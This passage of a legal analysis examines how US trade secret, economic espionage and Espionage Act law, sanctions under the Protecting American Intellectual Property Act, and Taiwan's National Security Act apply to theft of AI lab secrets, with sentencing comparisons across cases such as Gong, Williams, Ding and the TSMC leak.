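The guidelines define loss as the greater of the actual loss and the loss the thief intended. The two are usually the same and easy to count when someone steals cash. But the owner of a copied file still has the original, and if the FBI recovers the copy before anyone uses it, the owner may have lost little more than the cost of the investigation.

For trade secrets, the guidelines let a judge consider what the information cost to develop or how much value it lost through the crime. These amounts can differ widely. If the lab in the example spent $10 million on its recipe and agents seized the only copy at the airport, the development cost is $10 million and the lost value is close to zero. The judge's estimate need only be reasonable, but it must be an estimate of a loss. In *United States v. Pu* (2016), an employee had copied trading software from two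 financial firms, and the trial judge had used a development cost of about $12 million as the loss. The federal appeals court in Chicago set the sentence aside because the evidence did not show that the firms had lost that much or that Pu had meant them to.

Intended loss is also hard to prove, because it means harm the thief purposely tried to cause, not just harm the thief knew would follow. An engineer who copies files to do well in a new job may hardly have thought about the old employer's losses, let alone intended a particular amount. Even when the thief had a business plan, a court can get the amount wrong. In 2023, the appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the convictions of Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for drink-can coatings, but ordered a new sentencing because the trial judge had miscalculated the loss she intended.

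An AI lab's secrets would be particularly difficult to value. A training method may be worth a great deal, but only to a rival with the computing power to use it. It may also lose most of its value within a year, once other labs find it or something better. Model weights are easier to value, since a working copy could replace the original for many purposes. A prosecutor could plausibly start from the cost of training the model, though after *Pu* that figure would not be enough on its own if nobody had used the copy.

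Prosecutors and defendants often agree on a loss figure as part of a plea bargain. The defendant gives up a trial, and neither side has to risk a dispute between expert witnesses. The agreed figure can be far below what the owner thinks the secret is worth.

### Gong and Williams

Chenguang Gong's case shows how large that gap can be. Gong designed chips for a defense company near Los Angeles that makes infrared sensors, including some for satellites that detect missile launches and some for aircraft that evade heat-seeking missiles. The company hired him in January 2023. From the end of March until it dismissed him on April 26, he moved more than 3,600 files to three personal storage devices, over 1,800 of them after he had accepted a job at a main competitor. *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, put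 the value of the secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Gong pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets, and in November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. His plea agreement put the intended loss at more than $3.5 million, which adds 18 offense levels under the federal sentencing guidelines. A loss of $200 million would have added 26. Eight more levels would raise the bottom of a sentencing range from 46 months to 108, so the choice of figure may have shortened his sentence by five years. He also had to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution. Restitution covers only what the victim actually lost, which helps to explain why it was less than a thousandth of the claimed value of the secrets.

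Prosecutors did not charge Gong with economic espionage, although they had the kind of evidence about his motives that was missing in Ding's case. Between about 2014 and 2022, while working for other American technology companies, he applied many times to Chinese government talent programs and stressed the military uses of the chips he offered to develop. In a 2019 email, he wrote that he "took a risk" by going to China for the programs while working for a military contractor. But all of this happened before he joined the company whose files he was convicted of stealing, and he copied the second half of those files when he had an American job waiting for him. Prosecutors waited until sentencing to argue that the theft was the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. A judge can consider such evidence at sentencing without a jury finding it proved beyond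 reasonable doubt.

Peter Williams received a sentence almost twice as long for selling what he stole. Williams, an Australian, was a general manager at an American defense contractor that makes hacking tools for the US government and selected allies. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), he stole eight "zero-day exploits" between 2022 and 2025. These are techniques for attacking software through flaws that have no fix yet. He sold the exploits for cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a St. Petersburg broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer.

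Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, which together carry up to 20 years in prison. In February 2026, a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. Unlike an engineer who kept files on a drive at home, Williams could not argue that he had never passed the secrets on. Because the charges were for theft, prosecutors did not have to prove what he knew or intended about the broker's government customers.

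### Sentences compared

The table lists these two cases with Ding's and four cases that ended in economic espionage convictions. Hao Zhang and Xiaoqing Zheng are the defendants whose ties to Chinese state bodies prosecutors proved.

| Defendant and year of sentence | What the secrets concerned | Intended recipient or user | Convicted of | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, 2022 | Jet engine fan blades | The Chinese intelligence service he worked for | Conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage and theft of trade secrets | 20 years |
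| Xiaorong You, 2022 | Coatings for drink cans | A Chinese venture with state support | Economic espionage, trade secret offenses and wire fraud | 14 years, before the appeals court ordered a new sentencing |
| Peter Williams, 2026 | Hacking tools | A Russian broker | Theft of trade secrets | 7 years and 3 months |
| Chenguang Gong, 2025 | Missile-detection sensors | None proved | Theft of trade secrets | 3 years and 10 months |
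| Xiaoqing Zheng, 2023 | Turbines | His businesses in China | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 2 years |
| Hao Zhang, 2020 | Wireless chips | A venture with a Chinese state university | Economic espionage and theft of trade secrets | 18 months |
| Linwei Ding, 2026 | AI supercomputers | His start-up in China | Theft of trade secrets | 12 months minus a day |

Sentences in the economic espionage cases fall at both ends of the range. Xu was an intelligence officer who recruited employees of aviation companies, and Belgium extradited him to the United States after his arrest there. He got 20 years even though he never obtained the fan-blade design he was after. He served about six years, including his time in custody before the trial, and went home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. Zheng and Zhang were engineers with their own businesses, and they received shorter sentences than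 Gong and Williams did for trade secret theft, supposedly the lesser crime.

An AI engineer who takes files to start a company resembles Zheng, Zhang or Ding more than Xu, and could reasonably expect a sentence of one to four years if convicted. Someone who sells a lab's weights to a foreign broker could expect a considerably longer one. Seven cases are too few to establish a usual sentence, and they are not representative of trade secret prosecutions, since six involve China and the seventh Russia.

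### How often prosecutors bring these cases

Prosecutions are rare. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), a study of court filings by the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim, counted 190 cases against 276 people under the Act between 1996 and 2020, or about eight cases a year across all industries nationwide. Companies file far more civil trade secret suits in federal court each year.

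Economic espionage charges make up only a small part of the total. Defendants charged under the act are in a weak position. In federal courts generally, about nine in ten defendants plead guilty, and fewer than one in a hundred are acquitted at trial. Economic espionage trials have had more mixed outcomes, because a defendant may be convicted on some counts but not others, as Zheng was.

An engineer who copies files therefore faces a small chance of prosecution, but a high chance of conviction if charged. Companies' decisions not to report thefts keep the number of prosecutions low. A lab that reports a theft has to help prosecutors prove what the secret was and what it was worth, and may prefer to get the files back quietly.

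### Sanctions on the recipients

Williams's prison sentence did nothing to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that has his exploits. A civil suit would hardly have done more, since a broker in Russia can ignore an American judgment. Congress addressed this problem with the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 5, 2023. The Act directs the president to identify foreign companies and people involved in serious trade secret theft and cut them off from the American economy. The president does not need a court's approval before listing them.

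The text of the act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, covers four groups:

- foreign persons that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets;
- those that gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support;
- companies that either group owns or controls, or that act for them;
- the chief executives and directors of listed companies in the first two groups.

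The theft must have happened on or after the day the act took effect. It must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to the national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability of the United States. "Knowingly" includes cases where the recipient should have known. A foreign lab that hires an engineer and benefits from stolen files could therefore qualify even if it never asked for them.

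The president must impose at least five of twelve measures on a listed company. They include freezing its property, barring Americans from investing in it, blocking its bank transfers, banning exports to it and denying visas to its officers. For a listed individual, the act requires a property freeze and a visa ban. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest. The act does not authorize sanctions on imported goods, so a Chinese company listed for using stolen chip designs could still sell the chips in the United States unless another law barred it.

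The government did not use the act for more than three years. Then, on February 24, 2026, the day of Williams's sentencing, the State Department listed Operation Zero, its Russian owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. The act's Senate sponsors had been thinking mainly of China, according to King & Spalding. The Treasury Department listed all three that day under an older executive order on cyberattacks, which also freezes property and generally bars Americans from dealing with the people listed. The new act therefore probably made little practical difference to Operation Zero. But the law firm Steptoe notes that the act applies however the thief got the secret, so it does not require a cyberattack and also covers an employee who walks out with files.

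### The October listing of Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

Ding's case was of that kind. On October 19, 2026, the State Department listed his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, the incubator that had backed it. It also listed two MiraclePlus venture funds and a company wholly owned by one of them. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported the department's findings that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft and that MiraclePlus had supported it by giving Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. It said the department also found that the other three were linked to MiraclePlus by ownership or control.

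The State Department did not need to prove intent to benefit a foreign government, the point on which prosecutors lost in August, because the act does not require it. The Justice Department is now appealing the August acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The timing also complicates the sanctions, because Ding had uploaded more than half of the charged documents by the end of July 2022, five months before the act took effect. The State Department said only that the theft "occurred on or after January 5, 2023", which fits his uploads in the spring of that year.

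The case against MiraclePlus is weaker than the case against Zhisuan. Ding applied to the incubator at the end of May 2023, after the last of the charged copying, so its money cannot have paid for that copying. Prosecutors had also portrayed MiraclePlus as one of those he deceived. The State Department would presumably answer that Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's internal systems and promised to replicate them, which should have made an investor suspicious. The department may not have needed that argument, because the act mentions knowledge for those who commit or benefit from a theft but not for those who support one. An investor could apparently be listed for backing a founder without knowing he was a thief.

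It is also debatable whether this theft posed a significant threat to the United States. Chhabria thought Ding's conduct was feeble, and prosecutors had no evidence that anyone in China ever received the files. But the act allows sanctions for a theft that is only likely to cause such a threat, and Steptoe expected the government to read "significant threat" broadly enough to include AI. If Ding's theft qualifies, almost any theft of a leading lab's technology for a foreign company would too.

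*Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists five measures, the minimum under the act, against the MiraclePlus funds and the company one of them owns. The measures freeze property within American reach, limit loans from US banks, block foreign exchange and bank transfers under US jurisdiction, and bar Americans from making significant investments in these entities. Americans have until January 19, 2027, to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities, but this period does not cover dealings with Zhisuan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

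These measures hurt a company only as far as it needs dollars, American investors or American banks. Zhisuan, a Shanghai start-up whose founder is facing prison in the United States, probably had little left to lose. MiraclePlus had more to lose because it is an established investor, and some of the companies in its portfolio will want American customers or capital. However, both of its listed funds are yuan funds, which suggests that much of its money comes from inside China. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

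The act does not apply to Ding, because it covers only foreign persons and treats anyone who has a green card or is in the United States as American. It could still make a theft like his less attractive by making the stolen files harder to sell. A foreign investor that wants access to dollars now has a reason to ask how an engineer from an American lab learned to build what he is offering. The act expires on January 5, 2030, unless Congress renews it.

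## What does the Espionage Act add, and could it cover an AI lab's secrets?

Peter Williams sold a Russian broker hacking tools built for the US government and its allies, but he was convicted only of stealing trade secrets. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows much harsher sentences, up to life imprisonment or death for spying, and it also covers people who leak documents without seeking any gain. But it protects only national defense information, and an AI lab's own research probably falls outside that unless the government commissions or controls the work.

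The Espionage Act criminalizes only some disclosures of secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017), no single American statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. Whether a disclosure is criminal depends on what the person revealed, to whom, and with what intent. For most of the act's history, the government used it almost exclusively against foreign agents and the officials who gave them secrets. Prosecutions for leaks to the press have become more common only in recent decades.

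### Leaks, spying and codes

Section 793 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, covers gathering, passing on, keeping and losing national defense information. It applies to everyone, not only officials. To convict someone of gathering the information, prosecutors must prove "intent or reason to believe" that it would be used to injure the United States or help any foreign nation.

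Leak cases usually rely on two other parts of the section, which cover people who hold the information lawfully and people who do not. Suppose an intelligence analyst mails a secret report about a missile program to a newspaper. Prosecutors would have to prove that:

- the report related to the national defense;
- she gave it to someone who was not entitled to receive it;
- she acted willfully, which courts generally take to mean that she knew it was unlawful.

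If she described the program over the phone instead, prosecutors would also have to prove she had reason to believe that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. This is seldom hard to prove. In the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, a judge held that if a defendant had access to classified information, a jury can largely infer such reason from the information's classification.

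Her motive is not on the list. Wanting to expose a program that wasted billions of dollars would not be a defense, and neither would any benefit to the public from knowing. Judges have generally kept such evidence from juries, although it can affect the sentence. It also doesn't matter that she went to the press and not to a foreign government. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* and argued that Congress had meant the act only for spies. The federal appeals court in Richmond upheld his conviction in 1988.

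A person can also break section 793 without disclosing anything, by holding defense documents without authorization and willfully failing to return them to the official entitled to them. According to the law firm Combs Waterkotte, even gross negligence can be enough if someone loses information the government entrusted to them or lets it leave its proper place. Each violation carries up to 10 years in prison.

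Section 794, the spying offense, applies to anyone who gives defense information to a foreign government or its agent, or tries to, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is usually life in prison. A court can impose the death penalty only in limited circumstances, for example if the spy exposed an American agent who then died, or if the information directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans or another major element of defense. Spying for an ally is also a crime. Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, received a life sentence in 1987 and was paroled in 2015.

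Section 798 protects codes, code-breaking and other communications intelligence, and also carries a maximum sentence of 10 years. Unlike section 793, it requires the information to be classified, but prosecutors do not have to show that a disclosure could do damage. It also explicitly covers publishing. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator who gave transcripts of intercepted conversations to a blogger, pleaded guilty under section 798 and was sentenced to 20 months in prison in 2010.

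### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has separate rules for "Restricted Data". The term covers any information the government hasn't declassified about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material in them, or using that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it.

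Anyone who passes on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is 10 years if the person only had reason to believe that sharing the data would have that effect. In 2022, a judge sentenced Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, to more than 19 years for trying to sell submarine reactor designs to a foreign country. His wife, who acted as a lookout, got more than 21 years.

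It is less clear whether the government can keep private citizens from publishing nuclear information they worked out for themselves. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it. Trade secret law expressly protects people who discover a secret independently, but under the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the magazine's writer had no such protection.

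### Compared with theft of trade secrets

An ordinary leak and an ordinary trade secret theft have the same maximum sentence, but prosecutors have to prove quite different things.

| | Leaking or keeping defense information (section 793) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Irrelevant | Required |
| Efforts at secrecy | The government must have held the information closely, according to the courts | The owner must have taken reasonable measures |
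| Harm | Potential damage to the United States, or help to a foreign nation | Intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer injury |
| Intent to benefit someone | No requirement | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically |
| Keeping documents | A crime if the holder willfully fails to return them | A crime only if the holder knows that someone took them without authorization, and also has the intent in the rows above |
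| Carelessness | A crime if grossly negligent | No crime |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 10 years |

The row about benefit matters most for people who leak on principle. A lab employee who leaks for that reason has a good defense to a charge of trade secret theft, but an intelligence analyst who gives a journalist a classified assessment of a dangerous model has no comparable defense.

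The two laws also treat forgotten or hoarded files differently. In its dispute with Apple, OpenAI complains that an employer can accuse almost any former employee of keeping its files. Having old presentations in a cloud account isn't enough for a trade secret theft conviction, because prosecutors must also show a plan to benefit someone at the owner's expense. Under section 793, a former official who knowingly chooses to keep national defense papers can be convicted without any such plan.

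The sentencing guidelines widen the gap. They base a trade secret thief's sentence mainly on the estimated loss, but sentences for giving defense information to someone not entitled to it usually start at offense level 24, or level 29 if the information was top secret. For a first offender, level 29 means 87 to 108 months in prison before any reduction for pleading guilty. A trade secret thief would have to cause a loss of more than $65 million to start above level 29. Prosecutors in a leak case can therefore avoid arguing over what a secret is worth, an argument that may have shortened Chenguang Gong's sentence by years.

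### What leakers and spies have received

Sentences for leaks vary even more than those for trade secret theft. The table includes some cases in which the information went to friends or family, because the same section covers them.

| Defendant and year of sentence | What they did | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2013 | Gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables | 35 years |
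| David Petraeus, 2015 | Lent notebooks with classified information to his biographer | 2 years' probation and a $100,000 fine |
| Reality Winner, 2018 | Mailed a news site one report on Russian attacks on American election systems | 5 years and 3 months |
| Daniel Hale, 2021 | Gave a reporter documents about drone strikes | 3 years and 9 months |
| Joshua Schulte, 2024 | Gave WikiLeaks the CIA's hacking tools | 40 years, part of it for child sexual abuse images |
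| Jack Teixeira, 2024 | Posted documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group | 15 years |
| Asif Rahman, 2025 | Leaked documents about an Israeli plan to strike Iran, which then spread online | 3 years and 1 month |
| John Bolton, 2026 | Kept classified notes that he had emailed to his wife and daughter | 6 months |

Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, served about seven years because President Barack Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017. Morison, who had been sentenced to two years, received a pardon from President Bill Clinton in 2001, long after leaving prison. Winner and Hale received neither a commutation nor a pardon, though both left prison somewhat early under the ordinary release rules.

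Sentences depend heavily on how much the person leaked. Winner, Hale and Rahman each leaked a small number of documents and got between three and a little over five years. Gong got about the same for taking secrets supposedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Levandowski and Ding got much less. None of the three leakers did it for money. Manning, Schulte and Teixeira revealed far more and got far longer sentences than anyone in the trade secret cases who wasn't also convicted of economic espionage. Prosecutors attributed Schulte's leak to a grudge against his colleagues and managers at the CIA, so a defense based on good motives would have helped him little even if the law allowed one.

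Rank also seems to affect whether someone is charged under the Espionage Act. Petraeus was director of the CIA when investigators discovered that he had shared classified notebooks with his biographer. He was never charged under the Act, and instead pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor under a statute that forbids removing and keeping classified material. His biographer had a security clearance, and none of the classified material appeared in the book. But the notebooks contained the identities of covert officers and notes of talks with the president, and he at first lied to the FBI about the notebooks.

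John Bolton, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act to one count of unlawfully keeping defense information. ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026) reported that he had sent notes from his time in office to his family through personal email accounts. A hacker linked to Iran broke into the emails, and intelligence agencies judged some of their contents top secret. Prosecutors asked for five years, but Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced him to six months on December 4, 2026. Chuang did count it against Bolton that such an experienced official should have known better. Bolton also agreed to forfeit $2.25 million, roughly what he had earned from his memoir. His lawyer called the conduct careless and accused the administration of exaggerating it to punish a critic.

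Spies usually get long sentences, even for small sales. In January 2026, a judge in San Diego sentenced Jinchao Wei, a Navy sailor, to 16 years and 8 months for selling information about his ship to a Chinese intelligence officer for about $12,000. In 2025, Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, got seven years for selling military documents to a contact he believed was working for China. Schultz had pleaded guilty, while Wei was convicted at trial.

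People who leak secrets may have motives other than money. Nathan Laatsch worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which is responsible for catching people who misuse secrets. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to sending defense information to a foreign government, as Cullum (2026) reported in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. Laatsch was allegedly unhappy with the Trump administration. The FBI intercepted the documents by arranging a dead drop, a hidden place to leave material for a contact, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*.

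Someone can also leak to the public through a middleman. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) announced that the FBI arrested a contractor on October 23, 2026, for allegedly giving defense information to another person, who repeatedly posted classified material to an online publication. The contractor has not been convicted. The publication probably faces less risk of prosecution. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of 2017, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organization for publishing leaked classified information.

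### Could the act reach an AI lab's own research?

The Espionage Act clearly covers classified work that a lab does under a government contract. If an intelligence agency hires a lab to adapt a model for analyzing satellite images, the agency's data and the model's test results on the agency's tasks will normally be classified, and perhaps the adapted model too. The engineers who work on it need security clearances. An engineer who sends the classified test results to a journalist has done what Hale did, and the Act applies even though the engineer works for a private company.

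But selling to the government does not make everything else at the lab a defense secret. The training recipe for the lab's public chatbot remains the lab's own information after the contract. If the same engineer leaks that recipe, the lab can sue and prosecutors can consider a trade secret charge.

A prosecutor who wanted to go further would start with *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet agent in Los Angeles, had paid a naval intelligence employee for reports on Japanese activities in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and called national defense a "generic concept of broad connotations", which includes "related activities of national preparedness". The information does not have to be marked as classified, although courts tend to defer to officials about what is sensitive. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington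 (2026) write that people now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than ordinary commercial software. A prosecutor could tell a jury the same and argue that the weights of a leading model are part of national preparedness.

*United States v. Heine* (1945) makes that argument harder. Edmund Heine, a German-born American citizen, had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from magazines, books, catalogues, letters to manufacturers and conversations, and sent them to Germany before the war. The federal appeals court in New York overturned his espionage conviction, even though the reports concerned military aircraft and were useful to Germany. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have gathered the same information, and that the armed services had never tried to withhold it.

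Later courts developed this into a rule that defense information must be closely held. In *Morison*, the government also had to show that disclosure was at least "potentially damaging" to the United States or useful to a foreign government. A lab's unreleased weights are not public, so Heine's defense would fail. But courts have usually asked whether the US government held the information closely, and a private company's passwords and guards do not show that the government did.

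The wording of section 793 creates further problems for the prosecutor. It forbids giving information to a person "not entitled to receive it". The government's clearance rules settle who is entitled to classified documents, but no government rule settles who is entitled to a training method that belongs to OpenAI. The part about keeping documents fits even worse, because it punishes a failure to return them to the officer or employee of the United States who is entitled to them. An engineer who has kept a former employer's files owes them to the employer, and no federal officer or employee is entitled to them. A court asked to apply these phrases to ordinary company research would also worry about fair notice, since nobody at the lab could tell beforehand which of its thousands of documents were defense information.

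Section 794 does not use those phrases, so it would be the prosecutor's best chance. If an employee handed a leading model's weights to a foreign army's hacking unit, prosecutors would have to prove only that the weights related to the national defense and that the employee had reason to believe they would help the foreign country. That is a lower standard than the one for economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge. Section 794 would still not have saved the case against Ding, because it requires someone to deliver the information or try to, and prosecutors had no evidence that he had shown the files to anyone.

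Prosecutors have had other charges that more clearly apply. Williams's hacking tools and Gong's missile sensors were much closer to national defense than a chatbot is, yet both men were convicted of trade secret theft. It would be surprising if a court became the first to extend the Espionage Act to a commercial lab's own research when economic espionage already carries up to 15 years in prison per count.

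Officials also can't easily bring the research under the act by classifying it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets them classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions, but only when someone applies for a patent, and AI labs have good reasons not to.

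### Taiwan's law between the two

Taiwan has a crime that combines features of both systems. In May 2022, its legislature amended the National Security Act to protect the trade secrets of "national core key technologies". The act, published by the government's legal database, 全國法規資料庫, as *國家安全法* (2022), defines these as technologies whose loss abroad would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. They must also either need control for reasons such as defense or be capable of giving Taiwan a leading technology or a major industrial advantage. The cabinet must announce which technologies qualify and review the list regularly.

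The act then creates two offenses:

| | Acting for a foreign power | Intending use abroad |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove besides the theft or misuse | The person acted for a foreign state, China, Hong Kong, Macau, a hostile force, or a body that one of them set up or effectively controls | The person intended the secret for use in a foreign country, China, Hong Kong or Macau |
| Prison term | 5 to 12 years | 3 to 10 years |
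| Maximum fine | NT$100 million (about $3 million) | NT$50 million |

If the offender gained more than the maximum fine, the court can raise the fine to as much as ten times the gain. Attempts are crimes too. The court can also fine an employer if an employee commits the crime in the course of work, unless the person in charge did everything possible to prevent it. The law firm Lee and Li adds that some people who work on core technologies with government funding must get official approval before they travel to mainland China, both during that work and for three years after they stop.

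The information must belong to a company and meet the legal definition of a trade secret, as in trade secret law, and the government decides in advance which subjects deserve extra protection, as in classification. An engineer can therefore see from a public list that advanced chipmaking is covered, which is better notice than section 1832 gives. The offense of intending a secret to be used abroad also avoids the problem that defeated the espionage case against Ding. For much of the time he was copying Google's technology, he was planning to use it in China. If American law had contained this offense and had listed AI supercomputers, prosecutors could have ignored his later dealings with Chinese state bodies.

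The drawback is that prosecutors have to prove that the information is both a trade secret and a core technology. Liu Yi-chun, a Taiwanese prosecutor, complained in the Taipei Times (2023) that tying the two together makes convictions much harder and gives companies less protection. She preferred South Korea's law, which protects a core technology in its own right.

### The TSMC case

The first big test, which went well for prosecutors, concerned the 2-nanometer process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. The process was TSMC's most advanced manufacturing method at the time. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent supplies TSMC with chipmaking machines. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential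 information between 2023 and 2025. Tokyo Electron could use the information to improve its etching machines, which carve patterns into chips, and to win more orders from TSMC.

Two engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, opened internal documents on their work laptops, and Chen Li-ming photographed the screens with his phone, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. He logged in with the passwords of colleagues who did not know what he was doing, photographed the files and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming.

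TSMC reported irregularities to the authorities on July 8, 2025. Prosecutors detained three suspects that month and indicted them in August. They later charged Chen Wei-chieh, Tokyo Electron Taiwan, and its employee Lu Yi-yin, whom they accused of destroying evidence. On April 27, 2026, an intellectual property court convicted all of them.

| Defendant | Prosecutors asked for | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
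| Chen Li-ming | 14 years | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Not reported | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Not reported | 10 months, suspended, and a fine of NT$1 million |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | A fine of NT$120 million | A fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) |

The court would suspend the company's fine if it paid TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on July 30. The case took less than 13 months from TSMC's complaint.

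Nobody in this case was spying for a government. According to Newsday, the judge found that Chen Li-ming had mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance". The company he helped was Japanese and supplied the victim. An American court would have treated him as an ordinary trade secret thief. His ten-year sentence is more than twice as long as Gong's, though Gong's secrets concerned missile defense. It looks severe for a salesman who wanted to win orders, but he had persuaded current employees to betray their company for almost two years.

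Taiwan's treatment of his new employer differs more from American law. Prosecutors held Tokyo Electron Taiwan responsible because it had failed to supervise him properly or do enough to prevent the crime. They also found TSMC's secrets in its cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company was involved. That would matter a great deal under American trade secret law, as xAI learned when it could not show what OpenAI itself had done. In Taiwan, the employer has to show that it tried to prevent the theft. A similar rule in California would give every AI lab a strong reason to check what its new engineers bring with them, and perhaps also a reason to avoid hiring from rivals.

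Prosecutors have since brought a case that resembles the ones the legislature had in mind. In July 2026, they indicted a former TSMC manager for allegedly trying to leak core technologies to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026). Chen (2026) reported four defendants in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*. No court has yet decided whether they are guilty.

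### Proposals to classify AI research

The United States could also make the Espionage Act apply to frontier AI research by bringing that research under government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for doing so in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that labs could not protect their weights and key ideas from a determined foreign state, and he expected the government to eventually take charge of the most advanced work and move the researchers doing it into secure facilities. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

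More recent proposals have concentrated on oversight. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would treat AI "the way America already treats nuclear materials". Federal agencies would sort models by how dangerous they are, much as the Department of Energy grades nuclear hazards, and set safeguards for each level. They would publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement modeled on federal oversight of nuclear power plants and major financial institutions. Richards and Arrington also argue for independent oversight. None of this requires making a training method a state secret, though examiners would need access to some of the labs' own secrets.

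The government has been secretive about its AI rules. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by its August 1, 2026 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the framework as a de facto licensing system and noted that it was still unclear which models it covered. This secrecy does not make AI labs' research classified, but it suggests that the government would benefit if the research were.

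The case for classifying at least some research is that trade secret law is weak against foreign states. A lab cannot sue an intelligence service, and prosecution comes only after the secret is gone. Classification would require background checks, secure buildings and clear markings before a secret was lost. It would also end disputes over the secret's value and the defendant's economic intent, and a researcher who gave a method to a foreign government could face life in prison. Few people would think an ordinary confidentiality agreement was enough protection if a lab discovered how to use a model to disable air defenses.

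Classifying frontier research in general would do far more harm. Many of the labs' researchers are foreign citizens, who normally cannot get a security clearance, so the labs would lose some of the people who know the secrets best. Outside safety researchers would need the government's permission to examine the most important systems. Most smaller companies, unlike large ones, could not afford the cleared staff and secure buildings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the White House framework, which big companies had read while open-source developers were largely left out.

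The government would also have to decide how to handle independent discovery, because several labs often find the same method within months of each other. An ordinary classification order would bind people with clearances but leave a university group free to publish. To stop the university group too, Congress would need something like the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, applied to software that students can write on rented computers. The government tried a milder version in 1978, when it imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested.

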